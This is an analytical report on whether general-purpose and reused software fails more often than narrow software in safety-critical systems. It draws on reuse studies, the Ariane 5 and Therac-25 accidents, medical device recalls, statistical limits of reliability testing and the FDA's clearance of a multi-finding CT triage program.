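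Richard Selby found much the same in a 2005 study of 2,954 modules from 25 NASA systems. Modules reused without changes had the fewest faults per line. Heavily revised modules took the most effort to correct, more than newly written ones. If an applicant adapts a purchased component, its good record may therefore no longer apply. The unchanged modules were also small and made few calls to other parts of the system, so they may have been easier to get right in the first place.

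In *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007) searched for all the industrial evidence published between 1994 and 2005. Five of the eleven papers they found reported significantly lower fault density with systematic reuse. Their case study of a large telecom product also found lower fault density. The results agree fairly well, but companies are less likely to publish results from failed reuse programmes, and the studies were all observational, so none randomly assigned components to be shared or not.

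The reuse studies are also hard to apply to breadth, because reuse is the number of products that use a component and breadth is the number of functions it has. A square-root routine may be in millions of products and still have one function, while an aircraft maker's in-house operating system may have a hundred services and one user. The studies suggest that sharing code and leaving it unchanged reduces faults. They give no reason to think that adding functions reduces them, except that a component with more functions can attract more users.

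### Removing unused code

If breadth itself does harm, removing unneeded functions from a program should make it better. Security researchers call this debloating and have built tools that try to do it automatically, usually by recording which code runs in typical use and deleting the rest.

In 2019, Babak Amin Azad and colleagues removed unneeded functions from four popular web applications. This made the applications up to 46% smaller and removed dozens of known vulnerabilities, which is direct evidence that unneeded functions contain faults an attacker could use. Like the microkernel study, this study provides little evidence about accidental failures, because people who never used those functions might never have triggered the faults.

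Michael Brown and colleagues got less encouraging results in a broader 2024 test of ten debloating tools on 20 programs. On the medium and large programs, only 22% of attempts produced a version that passed basic checks. Across all the programs, only 13% of attempts produced a version that both kept the required behaviour and coped safely with the missing functions. The tools usually did little to improve security by the researchers' measures.

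In the earlier example, removing 80,000 unused lines from the broad component would cut its total from 50 faults to 10, but the product could still reach the same 10 as before. If the removal broke one function that the product does use, the reachable number would rise to 11. An avionics team that strips an operating system by hand and repeats the tests should do better than these tools. But it would still be changing well-used code, and Selby's results suggest that reused software loses its advantage when it is heavily revised.

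### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published a comparison of how often general-purpose and narrow implementations of the same certified function fail in similar use. Ballista comes closest in one respect, because it ran the same tests on the same functions in ten systems. But the systems differed in age, developers and customers as well as breadth, the inputs were artificial, and the functions were uncertified operating system calls.

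Comparing the reliability of general-purpose and narrow software would be hard. A manufacturer rarely pays to certify the same function twice, and fault records are usually confidential. At the highest assurance levels, failures should be so rare that two products could fly for decades without showing which was more reliable. Less critical software, such as the Level D products that Krodel found running on Windows NT and RTXC, would be more practical to study. These products fail often enough for their failures to be counted, and some of their makers have presumably built similar functions on both kinds of platform.

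## What do accidents and recalls show about reused and unneeded functions?

Accidents and recalls show that reused and unneeded functions can cause harm, usually because someone relied on an assumption that no longer held in a new setting. They do not show how often this happens. But investigators can trace a single fault from its origin to the harm, which the fault-density studies could not do, so their reports help show what a narrower design would have changed.

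### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its engine ignition sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure started in a function the rocket did not need.

The function was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The developers had taken this system almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Before launch, the function aligns the system by working out which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. Its results mean nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

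Ariane 4 had this feature so that engineers could restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed that they did not want to change software that had worked well.

The failure then took five steps:

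1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, which made one of the alignment function's values much larger than before.
2. The program tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, followed about 0.05 seconds later.
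4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned sharply and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The developers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, this was true of the variable that later caused the failure. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked whether it held for the new rocket. In the full flight simulations, a software model replaced the real unit, partly because engineers considered the unit already qualified.

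A narrower design would have prevented this failure. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off alignment at lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it. But protecting the conversion or confining the error to the alignment task, as a partition might, would also have prevented the failure. A ground test with the new trajectory would have exposed the problem. Removing unneeded functions would not have helped if the same error had been in a function that Ariane 5 needed.

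Tracing code to requirements, as DO-178C mandates, might not have caught the problem either, because the alignment function had a requirement inherited from Ariane 4. Someone would have had to ask whether that requirement still applied.

Tim Furniss of FlightGlobal reported that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. The alignment function ran for 40 seconds of each flight, about 38 minutes in total. Those trajectories always kept the value small, so another hundred Ariane 4 launches would have revealed nothing about how the function would behave on Ariane 5.

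### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), built the software partly from routines written for two earlier machines.

The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-20 produced either X-rays or electrons. Both were versions of older machines that worked without a computer, and both kept those machines' hardware interlocks, which block the beam if the machine is set up incorrectly. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some of the interlocks because the software could make the same checks.

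In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She typed fast and finished the correction within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The part of the program that set the beam had already read the X-ray settings and missed the change, while another part positioned the equipment for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. The same fault killed a second patient at the clinic that spring.

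The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. Fuses and breakers on the University of Chicago's Therac-20 sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class of students started using it, then not at all for months. After the Texas accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that certain ways of editing the settings triggered the fault. It had been only a nuisance because the interlocks kept the beam off each time. The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected its software and interlocks together, but AECL reused only the software in the Therac-25.

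Offering two kinds of beam contributed to the Therac-25 accidents, because the mix-up could not have happened on a machine with only one. But clinics wanted both kinds, and a single machine saved them from buying two, so electron treatment was not an unneeded function. The Therac-20 also offered both and had the same fault, but its interlocks protected patients.

Some of the faulty design was specific to this machine. AECL did not use a standard operating system. One programmer wrote the software over several years, including a custom program to schedule its tasks. These tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which one ran first. A good commercial operating system might have supplied tested mechanisms for coordinating the tasks, though the programmer would still have had to use those mechanisms correctly.

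AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the assumption that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for it selecting the wrong mode, without justifying either number.

Leveson and Turner warn that extensive use does not make reused or off-the-shelf software safe, and they think a clean rewrite may often be safer. But they treat safety as a property of the whole system. AECL's eventual remedy included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software did.

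### A duplicated chart at American Airlines

On the evening of 28 April 2015, a navigation chart application crashed on many American Airlines pilots' iPads. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch in iPad app delays dozens of American Airlines flights* (2015) reports that 24 flights were delayed that day and 30 the next morning.

The supplier, Jeppesen, traced the crash to two charts for Reagan National Airport in Washington (Van Wagenen, 2015, *American Airlines, Jeppesen Comment on EFB Crash that Grounded Flights*). The current chart and the one due to take effect the next day had the same title and index number. The application displayed new charts 24 hours early so that pilots could study them. When the new chart appeared, the application could not reconcile the two and shut down on the tablets of pilots who had marked the airport as a favourite. Pilots had to delete and reinstall the application,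 and some had to taxi back to the gate for a Wi-Fi connection.

Jeppesen called this a data problem, not a software problem. That is only partly convincing, because a program that shuts down when it reads a duplicate record handles bad input poorly, as did many operating system functions in the Ballista tests.

Quartz's *An iPad app glitch grounded several dozen American Airlines planes* reports that Apple confirmed neither the iPads' hardware nor their general-purpose operating system had crashed. The application that crashed was the most specialised software involved, and Jeppesen had made that version for American alone. A narrower application without the early preview might have avoided the crash, since the two charts would probably not have been visible together. The limits on what pilots may use tablets for also helped. Pilots could fall back on paper charts, and the airline cancelled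 no flights.

### Insulin pumps that depend on phones

Tandem Diabetes Care makes an insulin pump with an iPhone application that displays information from the pump and gives the user limited control over it. In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the application, which could crash. The phone's operating system then restarted it automatically, and it could crash again. The repeated restarts caused so much Bluetooth communication that they could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery.

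The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) lists 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, and the FDA put it in its most serious class. Tandem's first update did not fully solve the problem, and the company released another in August.

Automatic restart is a general-purpose feature that helps most applications, but here it helped turn a crash on the phone into a failure of the pump. A pump with no phone connection would have avoided this, but its users would have lost a convenient display and control. Tandem could also have limited how much battery the pump could use to communicate with the phone. That would have protected insulin delivery from a less important function, as a partition does, while keeping both.

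The following year the FDA (2025) warned people with diabetes that their phones might not deliver critical alerts. Users of glucose monitors, insulin pumps and similar devices had reported alerts that never arrived or that they could not hear. The American Hospital Association (2025) relayed the FDA's statement that some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including death. The FDA identified several causes:

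- settings such as "do not disturb", or an application that the phone puts to sleep after a period without use;
- new accessories, such as wireless earphones or car audio, that change the volume of alerts or block them;
- operating system updates that the medical application does not support.

A patient who turns on "Do not disturb" can miss a medical application's alerts even when the phone works as intended and the application meets all of its requirements. A dedicated receiver without such settings would avoid the problem, but the patient would have to carry and charge a second device, and might leave it at home.

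The FDA advised patients to turn off automatic operating system updates until the device maker confirmed its application was compatible, and to check their alert settings at least once a month. This advice makes patients responsible for some of the testing. Turning off updates may also delay security fixes, which the FDA says can change alert settings too.

### Breadth, or assumptions that nobody checked?

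These cases give some support to the view that breadth is dangerous. Ariane 5 would have survived without the alignment function, and a phone without "do not disturb" could not have used it to silence an alarm. Extra functions can also make bad assumptions harder to find. Engineers had little reason to study how the alignment function behaved in flight, because it served no purpose there. Each extra function brings its own assumptions, so a narrow product usually has fewer to check.

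But mistaken assumptions explain the worst accidents better than the number of functions does. The Ariane developers assumed that one value would stay small, and AECL relied on software whose faults had been caught by hardware in an earlier machine. Either assumption could have failed in a component with a single function. Ariane's inertial reference system was a fairly narrow product, and it became dangerous when engineers moved it to a faster rocket.

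The Therac-25 also shows that removing parts of a system can be harmful. AECL dropped the interlocks because they seemed to duplicate what the software did. An engineer who strips unneeded code from an operating system could make a similar mistake by removing a check that seems redundant.

Devices with narrow functions also fail. In April 2011 Moog Medical recalled a range of portable infusion pumps, which deliver doses of a drug. EEJournal (2012) quotes the FDA's announcement that a software anomaly could shut the pump down, which might interrupt treatment and lead to serious injury or death. Reused code may have contributed, but few devices have a much narrower function.

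Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 fit the second explanation better, because engineers could have prevented both accidents by checking an assumption, without removing any functions. The missed alerts are better evidence against breadth, because a phone's owner can change its settings, accessories and software after the device maker has finished testing.

### Can recall data be sorted by breadth?

Recall statistics cover far more failures than accident reports do, but researchers have not sorted them by how broad the software is. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) searched for computer-related words in the reasons given for FDA recalls from 2006 to 2011, then reviewed about 4,200 possible matches by hand. They classed 1,210 of the 5,294 recalls (22.9%) as computer-related, a category that includes hardware and battery faults as well as software faults. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory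 Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, used the FDA's 42 root-cause categories to study recalls of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, and counted AI devices separately. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also covers recalls of AI devices.

| Analysis | Devices | Recalls | Due to software |
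|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | All types, 2006–2011 | 5,294 | 778 (14.7%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 510(k) devices without AI | 43,100 | 3,715 (9%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 510(k) devices with AI | 162 | 75 (46%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 510(k) devices with AI | 113 | 85 (75%) |

The first two rows use different classifications of causes, so they do not show that software improved. The last two rows differ widely on AI devices. They cover different sets of devices, and manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the 162 recalls in Chen's data. Even if all 37 turned out to be software faults, the software share would rise only to 69%.

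Recall statistics also depend on the unit counted. Software caused 64% of the computer-related recalls in Alemzadeh's data, but those recalls affected only 19% of the recalled devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) distinguishes between counts of recalled devices, recall numbers, pairings of the two, and underlying problems. MedTech Dive reports the paper's figures as 182 recall events for 60 of 950 AI devices.

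None of the FDA's 42 cause categories shows whether a fault lay in reused code or in a function the device did not need. The nearest is "software in the use environment", which accounts for 93 of the 43,100 recalls (about 0.2%). The true number of failures involving a host computer could be much higher. Tandem's recall, for example, could reasonably go under "software design", because the application itself was faulty. A quarter of the recalls are labelled "other" or "under investigation by firm".

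*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing types of product. It followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They had recalled 2.1% of the standalone software products and 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware. These rates do not measure breadth either, because hardware has batteries and moving parts that can fail, and a standalone program can have one function or twenty. Ren and colleagues list intended function among the factors they did not examine.

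Researchers could add data on breadth by hand, recording how many functions each recalled product had, whether the failed code came from an earlier product, and whether the product needed that code. Detailed notices, such as the one for Tandem, would provide some of this information, but many recall records give only a brief reason. Automated methods have the same difficulty. For example, the model in *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026) predicts a recall's severity and root cause, but it is trained on the root causes reported in the records.

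### Why accidents do not give a failure rate

Sorting recalls by breadth would still not show whether broad products fail more often, because calculating a failure rate also requires the number of products that did not fail. Suppose manufacturers recall 20 of 1,000 phone-based devices and 5 of 100 dedicated ones. Phone-based devices then account for 80% of the recalls, but their recall rate is 2%, compared with 5% for dedicated devices.

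The number of deaths also depends on how ill the patients are. Among the types of safety-critical device that Alemzadeh and colleagues listed, pacemakers, defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for nearly all the deaths. These devices have fairly narrow functions, but they are common, and their failures are more likely to kill because they keep very ill people alive.

Famous accidents are an even less representative sample. People still study Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 because reuse went badly wrong, while nobody investigates a reused component that works. Some failures also go unrecognised. The students in Chicago triggered the Therac fault repeatedly, but it looked like a minor electrical problem until people had died elsewhere.

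Even Tandem's unusually complete figures do not provide a comparable injury rate. The 224 injuries among 85,863 devices amount to about one for every 383 devices over roughly two months. But the count includes only reported injuries, and there is no matching figure for similar pumps with a dedicated remote control.

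## How much testing or service experience does each added function need?

A maker cannot get a failure rate from accident records and has to run the software and count the failures. Each added function needs about as much failure-free testing as the first if the maker wants the same limit on its failure probability and cannot justify using evidence from one function for another. Modest targets require hundreds or thousands of tests per function. No practical amount of testing can show that even one function meets the rates aviation allows for catastrophic failures.

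### What a run without failures proves

Suppose engineers test the dose calculator on *n* prescriptions, which they pick independently and in the proportions a clinic would use, and it gets every one right. If it really fails with probability *p* on each prescription, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

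(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand correct answers therefore bound the failure probability at 0.3%, and 10,000 bound it at 0.03%.

The 95% confidence figure means that software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. To say that the software has a 95% probability of meeting the bound, an assessor also needs a judgment, made before the tests, of how good the software was likely to be.

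The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 related observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the prescriptions come in groups of ten near-copies that pass or fail together, 10,000 tests count as only 1,000, and the bound is again 0.3%. Salako (2022) reports in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

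### Why testing alone cannot show 10⁻⁹

For software that runs continuously and fails at a rate λ per hour, the chance of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, engineers need a clean run long enough to bring this chance down to 1%:

*t* = −ln(0.01)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 525 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

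In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) set a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

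They also examined two shortcuts. A reliability growth model extrapolates from how much reliability improves as engineers fix faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first repair and the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

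The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. To show that their own versions are independent enough, engineers have to measure how often the versions fail together, and that rate must be about as low as the target failure rate.

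Rarely used functions are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years. They considered this optimistic, because slow systems usually do more work per input and somebody has to check each answer. A flight control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

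Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it with the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that software will survive another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of another billion. An observer who ends up confident that the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour must have been nearly that confident before the test.

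Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process could justify such confidence. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected probability that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes give 92%. Even that figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

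In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the same two researchers said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, though others often credited them with one. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulator and their procedure for recognising a wrong answer.

### Starting with some confidence

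Littlewood and Strigini have also helped develop the main reply to their own argument. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, extend the earlier idea that DO-178C evidence raises the probability that software is perfect, or fault-free, to a whole series of flights. If a faulty version would fail on any given flight with probability *q*, then

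P(no failure in *n* flights) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If the evidence justifies 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, the chance that it never fails during its lifetime is at least 99%, however long that lifetime is.

Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses whichever value gives the worst prediction. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the software is fault-free, and it then completes 1,000 flights without failure. The chance of another 1,000 failure-free flights is at least 97%, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no opinion. The chance of another 10,000 is at least 93%.

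A thousand test flights cannot cover the hundreds of millions of flights an aircraft type may make. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers at first need confidence only in the first six months or so of operation, when the fleet is small. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet, and so on. They contend that this explains how aviation certification works in practice. It also means the first passengers fly on weaker evidence than later ones.

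The argument depends on the source of the 90% figure. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past projects, eight successes would support 90% and 98 would support 99%. But a project counts as a success only if its software has no dangerous faults, and engineers may need decades of service to be sure of that. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 comparable systems they would expect ever to fail, or counting failures among systems already in use. They offered this as a research proposal and reported no results.

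Zhao and colleagues need less from the assessor, who states only how likely it is that the failure rate already meets some engineering goal. Many different beliefs fit that statement, and their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the least favourable one. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a function fails no more than once in a million demands, and wants 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The method requires about 7,500 failure-free demands, while the 3/*n* rule requires 30,000. (The comparison is rough, because "confidence" has a different meaning in each.)

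The saving is much less useful at the strictest level. With 90% prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻¹¹ per hour, showing 10⁻⁹ per hour with 99% confidence takes about 2.4 billion hours instead of 4.6 billion. An assessor who started with 99% confidence would need no test, so the dispute is about whether anyone can justify that starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

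### The same software in a different product

All these calculations assume that the tests match how people will use the software. Engineers describe that use with an operational profile, which records how often people use each function and how often each type of input occurs.

Suppose a component has handled 10,000 demands without failure, 9,000 on function A and 1,000 on function B. For a product that uses the two functions in the same proportions, the bound on the overall failure probability is 3/10,000 = 0.0003. A new product uses B for 90% of its demands, so its failure probability is

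0.1 × P(A fails) + 0.9 × P(B fails).

In the worst case consistent with the failure-free record, A never fails and B fails as often as 1,000 failure-free demands allow, which is 3/1,000 = 0.003. The new bound is 0.9 × 0.003 = 0.0027, nine times the old bound of 0.0003, although the software has not changed. The maker would need another 8,000 failure-free demands on B to restore the old bound.

With more functions, the maker can divide each function's share of future use by the number of demands it has handled without failure, then multiply the largest result by three. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) similarly divides the operational profile into parts, each with its own usage probability and tests.

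A new function has no record. Suppose the developer adds function C to the original product, and customers use it for 1% of demands. The existing record can't rule out that C fails every time, so the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.03% to just over 1%. A hundred tests of C without a failure would bring it back to 0.03%. That is little work, but it would show only that C fails less than 3% of the time, which is not enough if C is the function that stops an overdose.

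Measured failure rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were 90% of the first kind would get correct answers to about 87% of them, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

Counting faults would not reveal such differences. Zhao also cites a study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that caused a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

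### What service history can show

A general-purpose component often has a very large service record, but most of it comes from customers with different operational profiles. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose an operating system has run for ten million hours without a serious failure, and an avionics supplier needs a routine that was active for 0.01% of that time. Only 1,000 hours of the record are relevant to the routine, which bounds its failure rate at 0.003 per hour of use. If the vendor never recorded which routines its customers used, the supplier cannot calculate this bound.

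DO-178C deals with this by requiring an analysis of what the earlier use exercised. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, a report for the FAA, set out the conditions. Among other things, the applicant has to:

- show that the relevant functions ran in all their operating modes, with the relevant combinations of inputs;
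- compare the old hardware and operating environment with the new ones;
- identify changes to the software during the period, and check whether they make the earlier record irrelevant;
- show that the count of hours or demands is accurate and complete;
- explain any rising trend in problem reports, and confirm that every safety-related problem has been corrected.

These conditions serve much the same purpose as the calculation for functions A and B, but they rely on engineering judgement.

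Mutuel and colleagues found that no applicants were using software service history for certification credit, partly because airlines' records were not detailed enough. They proposed a simpler scheme that sets a minimum period of service for each level. The table compares their minimum periods with the 3/*n* rule, assuming no failures.

| Level | Proposed minimum service (hours) | 95% bound on failures per hour | Allowed probability of the failure condition per hour |
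|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 100 | 3 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | 1 | 3 | 10⁻³ |

At every level, the bound is 3,000 times the allowed probability. Their formula explains part of the gap, because it allows a higher failure rate for a component that contributes only a small part of the system's risk. If a Level A component contributed a thousandth of that risk, it could fail once in a million hours. But a component with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of running for a million hours without failing. The proposed periods could therefore add to other evidence but not replace it.

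*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) supposes that the component behind the Ariane 5 failure had worked without error in all 116 Ariane 4 missions. The 3/*n* rule would then bound its failure probability at 2.6% per mission, but only on Ariane 4.

### The cost of each added task

Showing that one task fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 failure-free tests. One existing program looks for eleven findings on CT scans. Showing the same limit separately for each finding would take about 3,300 tests.

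The maker could instead run 300 tests in total, about 27 per task. If all of them passed, the 1% bound would hold for a customer who used all eleven tasks equally often. But the bound for any single task would be about 11%, so one of them could still fail 10% of the time.

Covering more tasks also makes it harder for good software to pass. If every task fails once in 1,000 attempts, the product has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests on one task without a failure, but only a 4% chance of passing all 3,300. The maker would need a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

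A maker who tests eleven tasks and sells whichever ones pass risks selling some that should have been rejected. Suppose every task fails just over 1% of the time and should be rejected. Each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, so the chance that at least one passes is about 43%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 540 tests per task, or about 5,900 in all.

These figures cover the tasks one at a time. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and bounding every pair at 1% would take another 16,500 tests if any two tasks might interfere. Partitioning can make most of those tests unnecessary if it demonstrably prevents interference. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting critical functions in separate, simple subsystems for this reason, and they saw the plans to combine avionics software on a few large computers as a move away from such separation.

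The simplest justification for sharing evidence between tasks is a test that exercises several of them at once. A CT scan of a healthy patient tests all eleven findings for false alarms, so 300 such scans could bound the false-alarm rate of every finding at 1%. These scans can't measure how often the software misses a finding, so the maker also needs about 300 patients with each condition, though a patient with two conditions counts towards both.

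If two functions call the same routine with the same kinds of input, tests of either function count as tests of the routine. The maker still has to test whatever is specific to each function and show that the inputs are alike. A routine that works for small values may overflow on larger ones, as code reused from Ariane 4 did on Ariane 5.

A maker can also share evidence between tasks by estimating all their failure rates together, so that results on ten tasks inform the estimate for an eleventh. Zhao suggests this approach, called partial pooling, for small groups of users with little data of their own. It assumes that failure rates vary in a regular way from task to task, and ten clean results would be misleading if the eleventh task were hard for a reason the others did not share. To justify the assumption, a maker would need results from earlier products showing that performance on some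 tasks correctly predicted performance on others, including tasks on which the products did badly.

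## How has the FDA handled learned systems that perform several tasks?

The FDA has cleared learned systems that perform several tasks when the maker could list the tasks and test each one, or could keep the learned part away from the most dangerous decision. It has not settled how to handle systems whose tasks nobody can list. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper in which it considered testing such products somewhat the way doctors are tested, but it set no rules. A general chatbot may fall outside the device rules if its maker claims no medical use.

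### One program, eleven conditions

In January 2026 the FDA cleared CARE, a program from the company Aidoc that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven urgent conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and spleen injury (FDA, 2026). When it finds signs of one, it alerts the hospital's specialists so they can look at the scan sooner. A doctor still reads every scan in full, and unflagged scans stay in the usual queue.

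Aidoc made CARE by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training it further on labelled examples of particular tasks. The program is locked, so it does not keep learning in use. CARE can flag only items on a fixed list, whatever else the foundation model could do, so Aidoc could set a goal for every output before the test.

The predicate was an Aidoc program that detects only aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Dissection is not one of CARE's eleven conditions, but the FDA accepted that the two programs have the same intended use because both flag urgent cases for earlier review. CARE's flags are meant only to change the order in which doctors read scans, whereas the ultrasound claim about breast lesions could have led a doctor to delay a biopsy.

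Aidoc tested CARE on past scans from six US sites. Three senior radiologists decided which conditions each scan showed. Every condition had its own set of 280 scans, about half of them positive, and some scans served for several conditions, so Aidoc needed 1,769 different scans instead of 3,080. The goals were the same for all eleven:

| Measure | Meaning | Goal | Lowest result | Highest result |
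|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random scan with the condition scores higher than a random scan without it | Above 0.95 | 0.974 (small bowel obstruction) | 1.00 (spleen injury) |
| Sensitivity | Share of scans with the condition that CARE flags | 80% | 94.0% (obstructive kidney stone) | 99.3% (spleen injury) |
| Specificity | Share of scans without the condition that CARE leaves unflagged | 80% | 95.7% (abscess) | 99.3% (large bowel obstruction and kidney injury) |

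These estimates are imprecise because there were about 140 positive scans per condition. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to kidney stones, for example, is 88.9% to 97.2%. But every interval for sensitivity and specificity is above the 80% goal.

The goals apply to each condition separately and do not get stricter as the list grows. Suppose a patient has none of the eleven conditions, and CARE's errors on different conditions are independent. Multiplying the eleven specificities gives a 76% chance of no flag, so about 24% of such patients would get at least one false flag. If the errors fell on the same patients as far as possible, the figure would be 4.3%. Aidoc's summary does not report the true figure. A program that only just met the 80% goal for every condition would wrongly flag

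1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 91%

of these patients, again assuming independence. The authority that certified Concorde dealt with a similar problem by setting a total and dividing it among all the catastrophic failure conditions.

False flags make other patients wait longer when a radiologist reads flagged scans first, even though CARE never moves a scan down the queue. For each condition, Aidoc tested four alternative settings that trade sensitivity against specificity. For abscesses, the most sensitive setting catches 99.3% of cases with a specificity of 87.2%, and the most specific catches 94.2% with a specificity of 98.6%.

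CARE is not the only product of this kind. The FDA has also cleared a2z-Unified-Triage, which flags seven findings.

### Is CARE worse than Aidoc's single-finding programs?

If breadth made learned software less accurate, we might expect CARE to do worse than Aidoc's single-finding programs. Two of those programs have recent FDA records. One looks for free gas in the abdomen, often a sign of a perforated bowel, and the FDA (2025) cleared a new version of it. The other looks for dissection, and its figures come from the FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*.

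| Program | Findings | Test scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mean time to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection (K251406) | 1 | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% | 10.7 seconds |
| Free gas (K253265) | 1 | 394 | 94.2% | 94.6% | 10.4 seconds |
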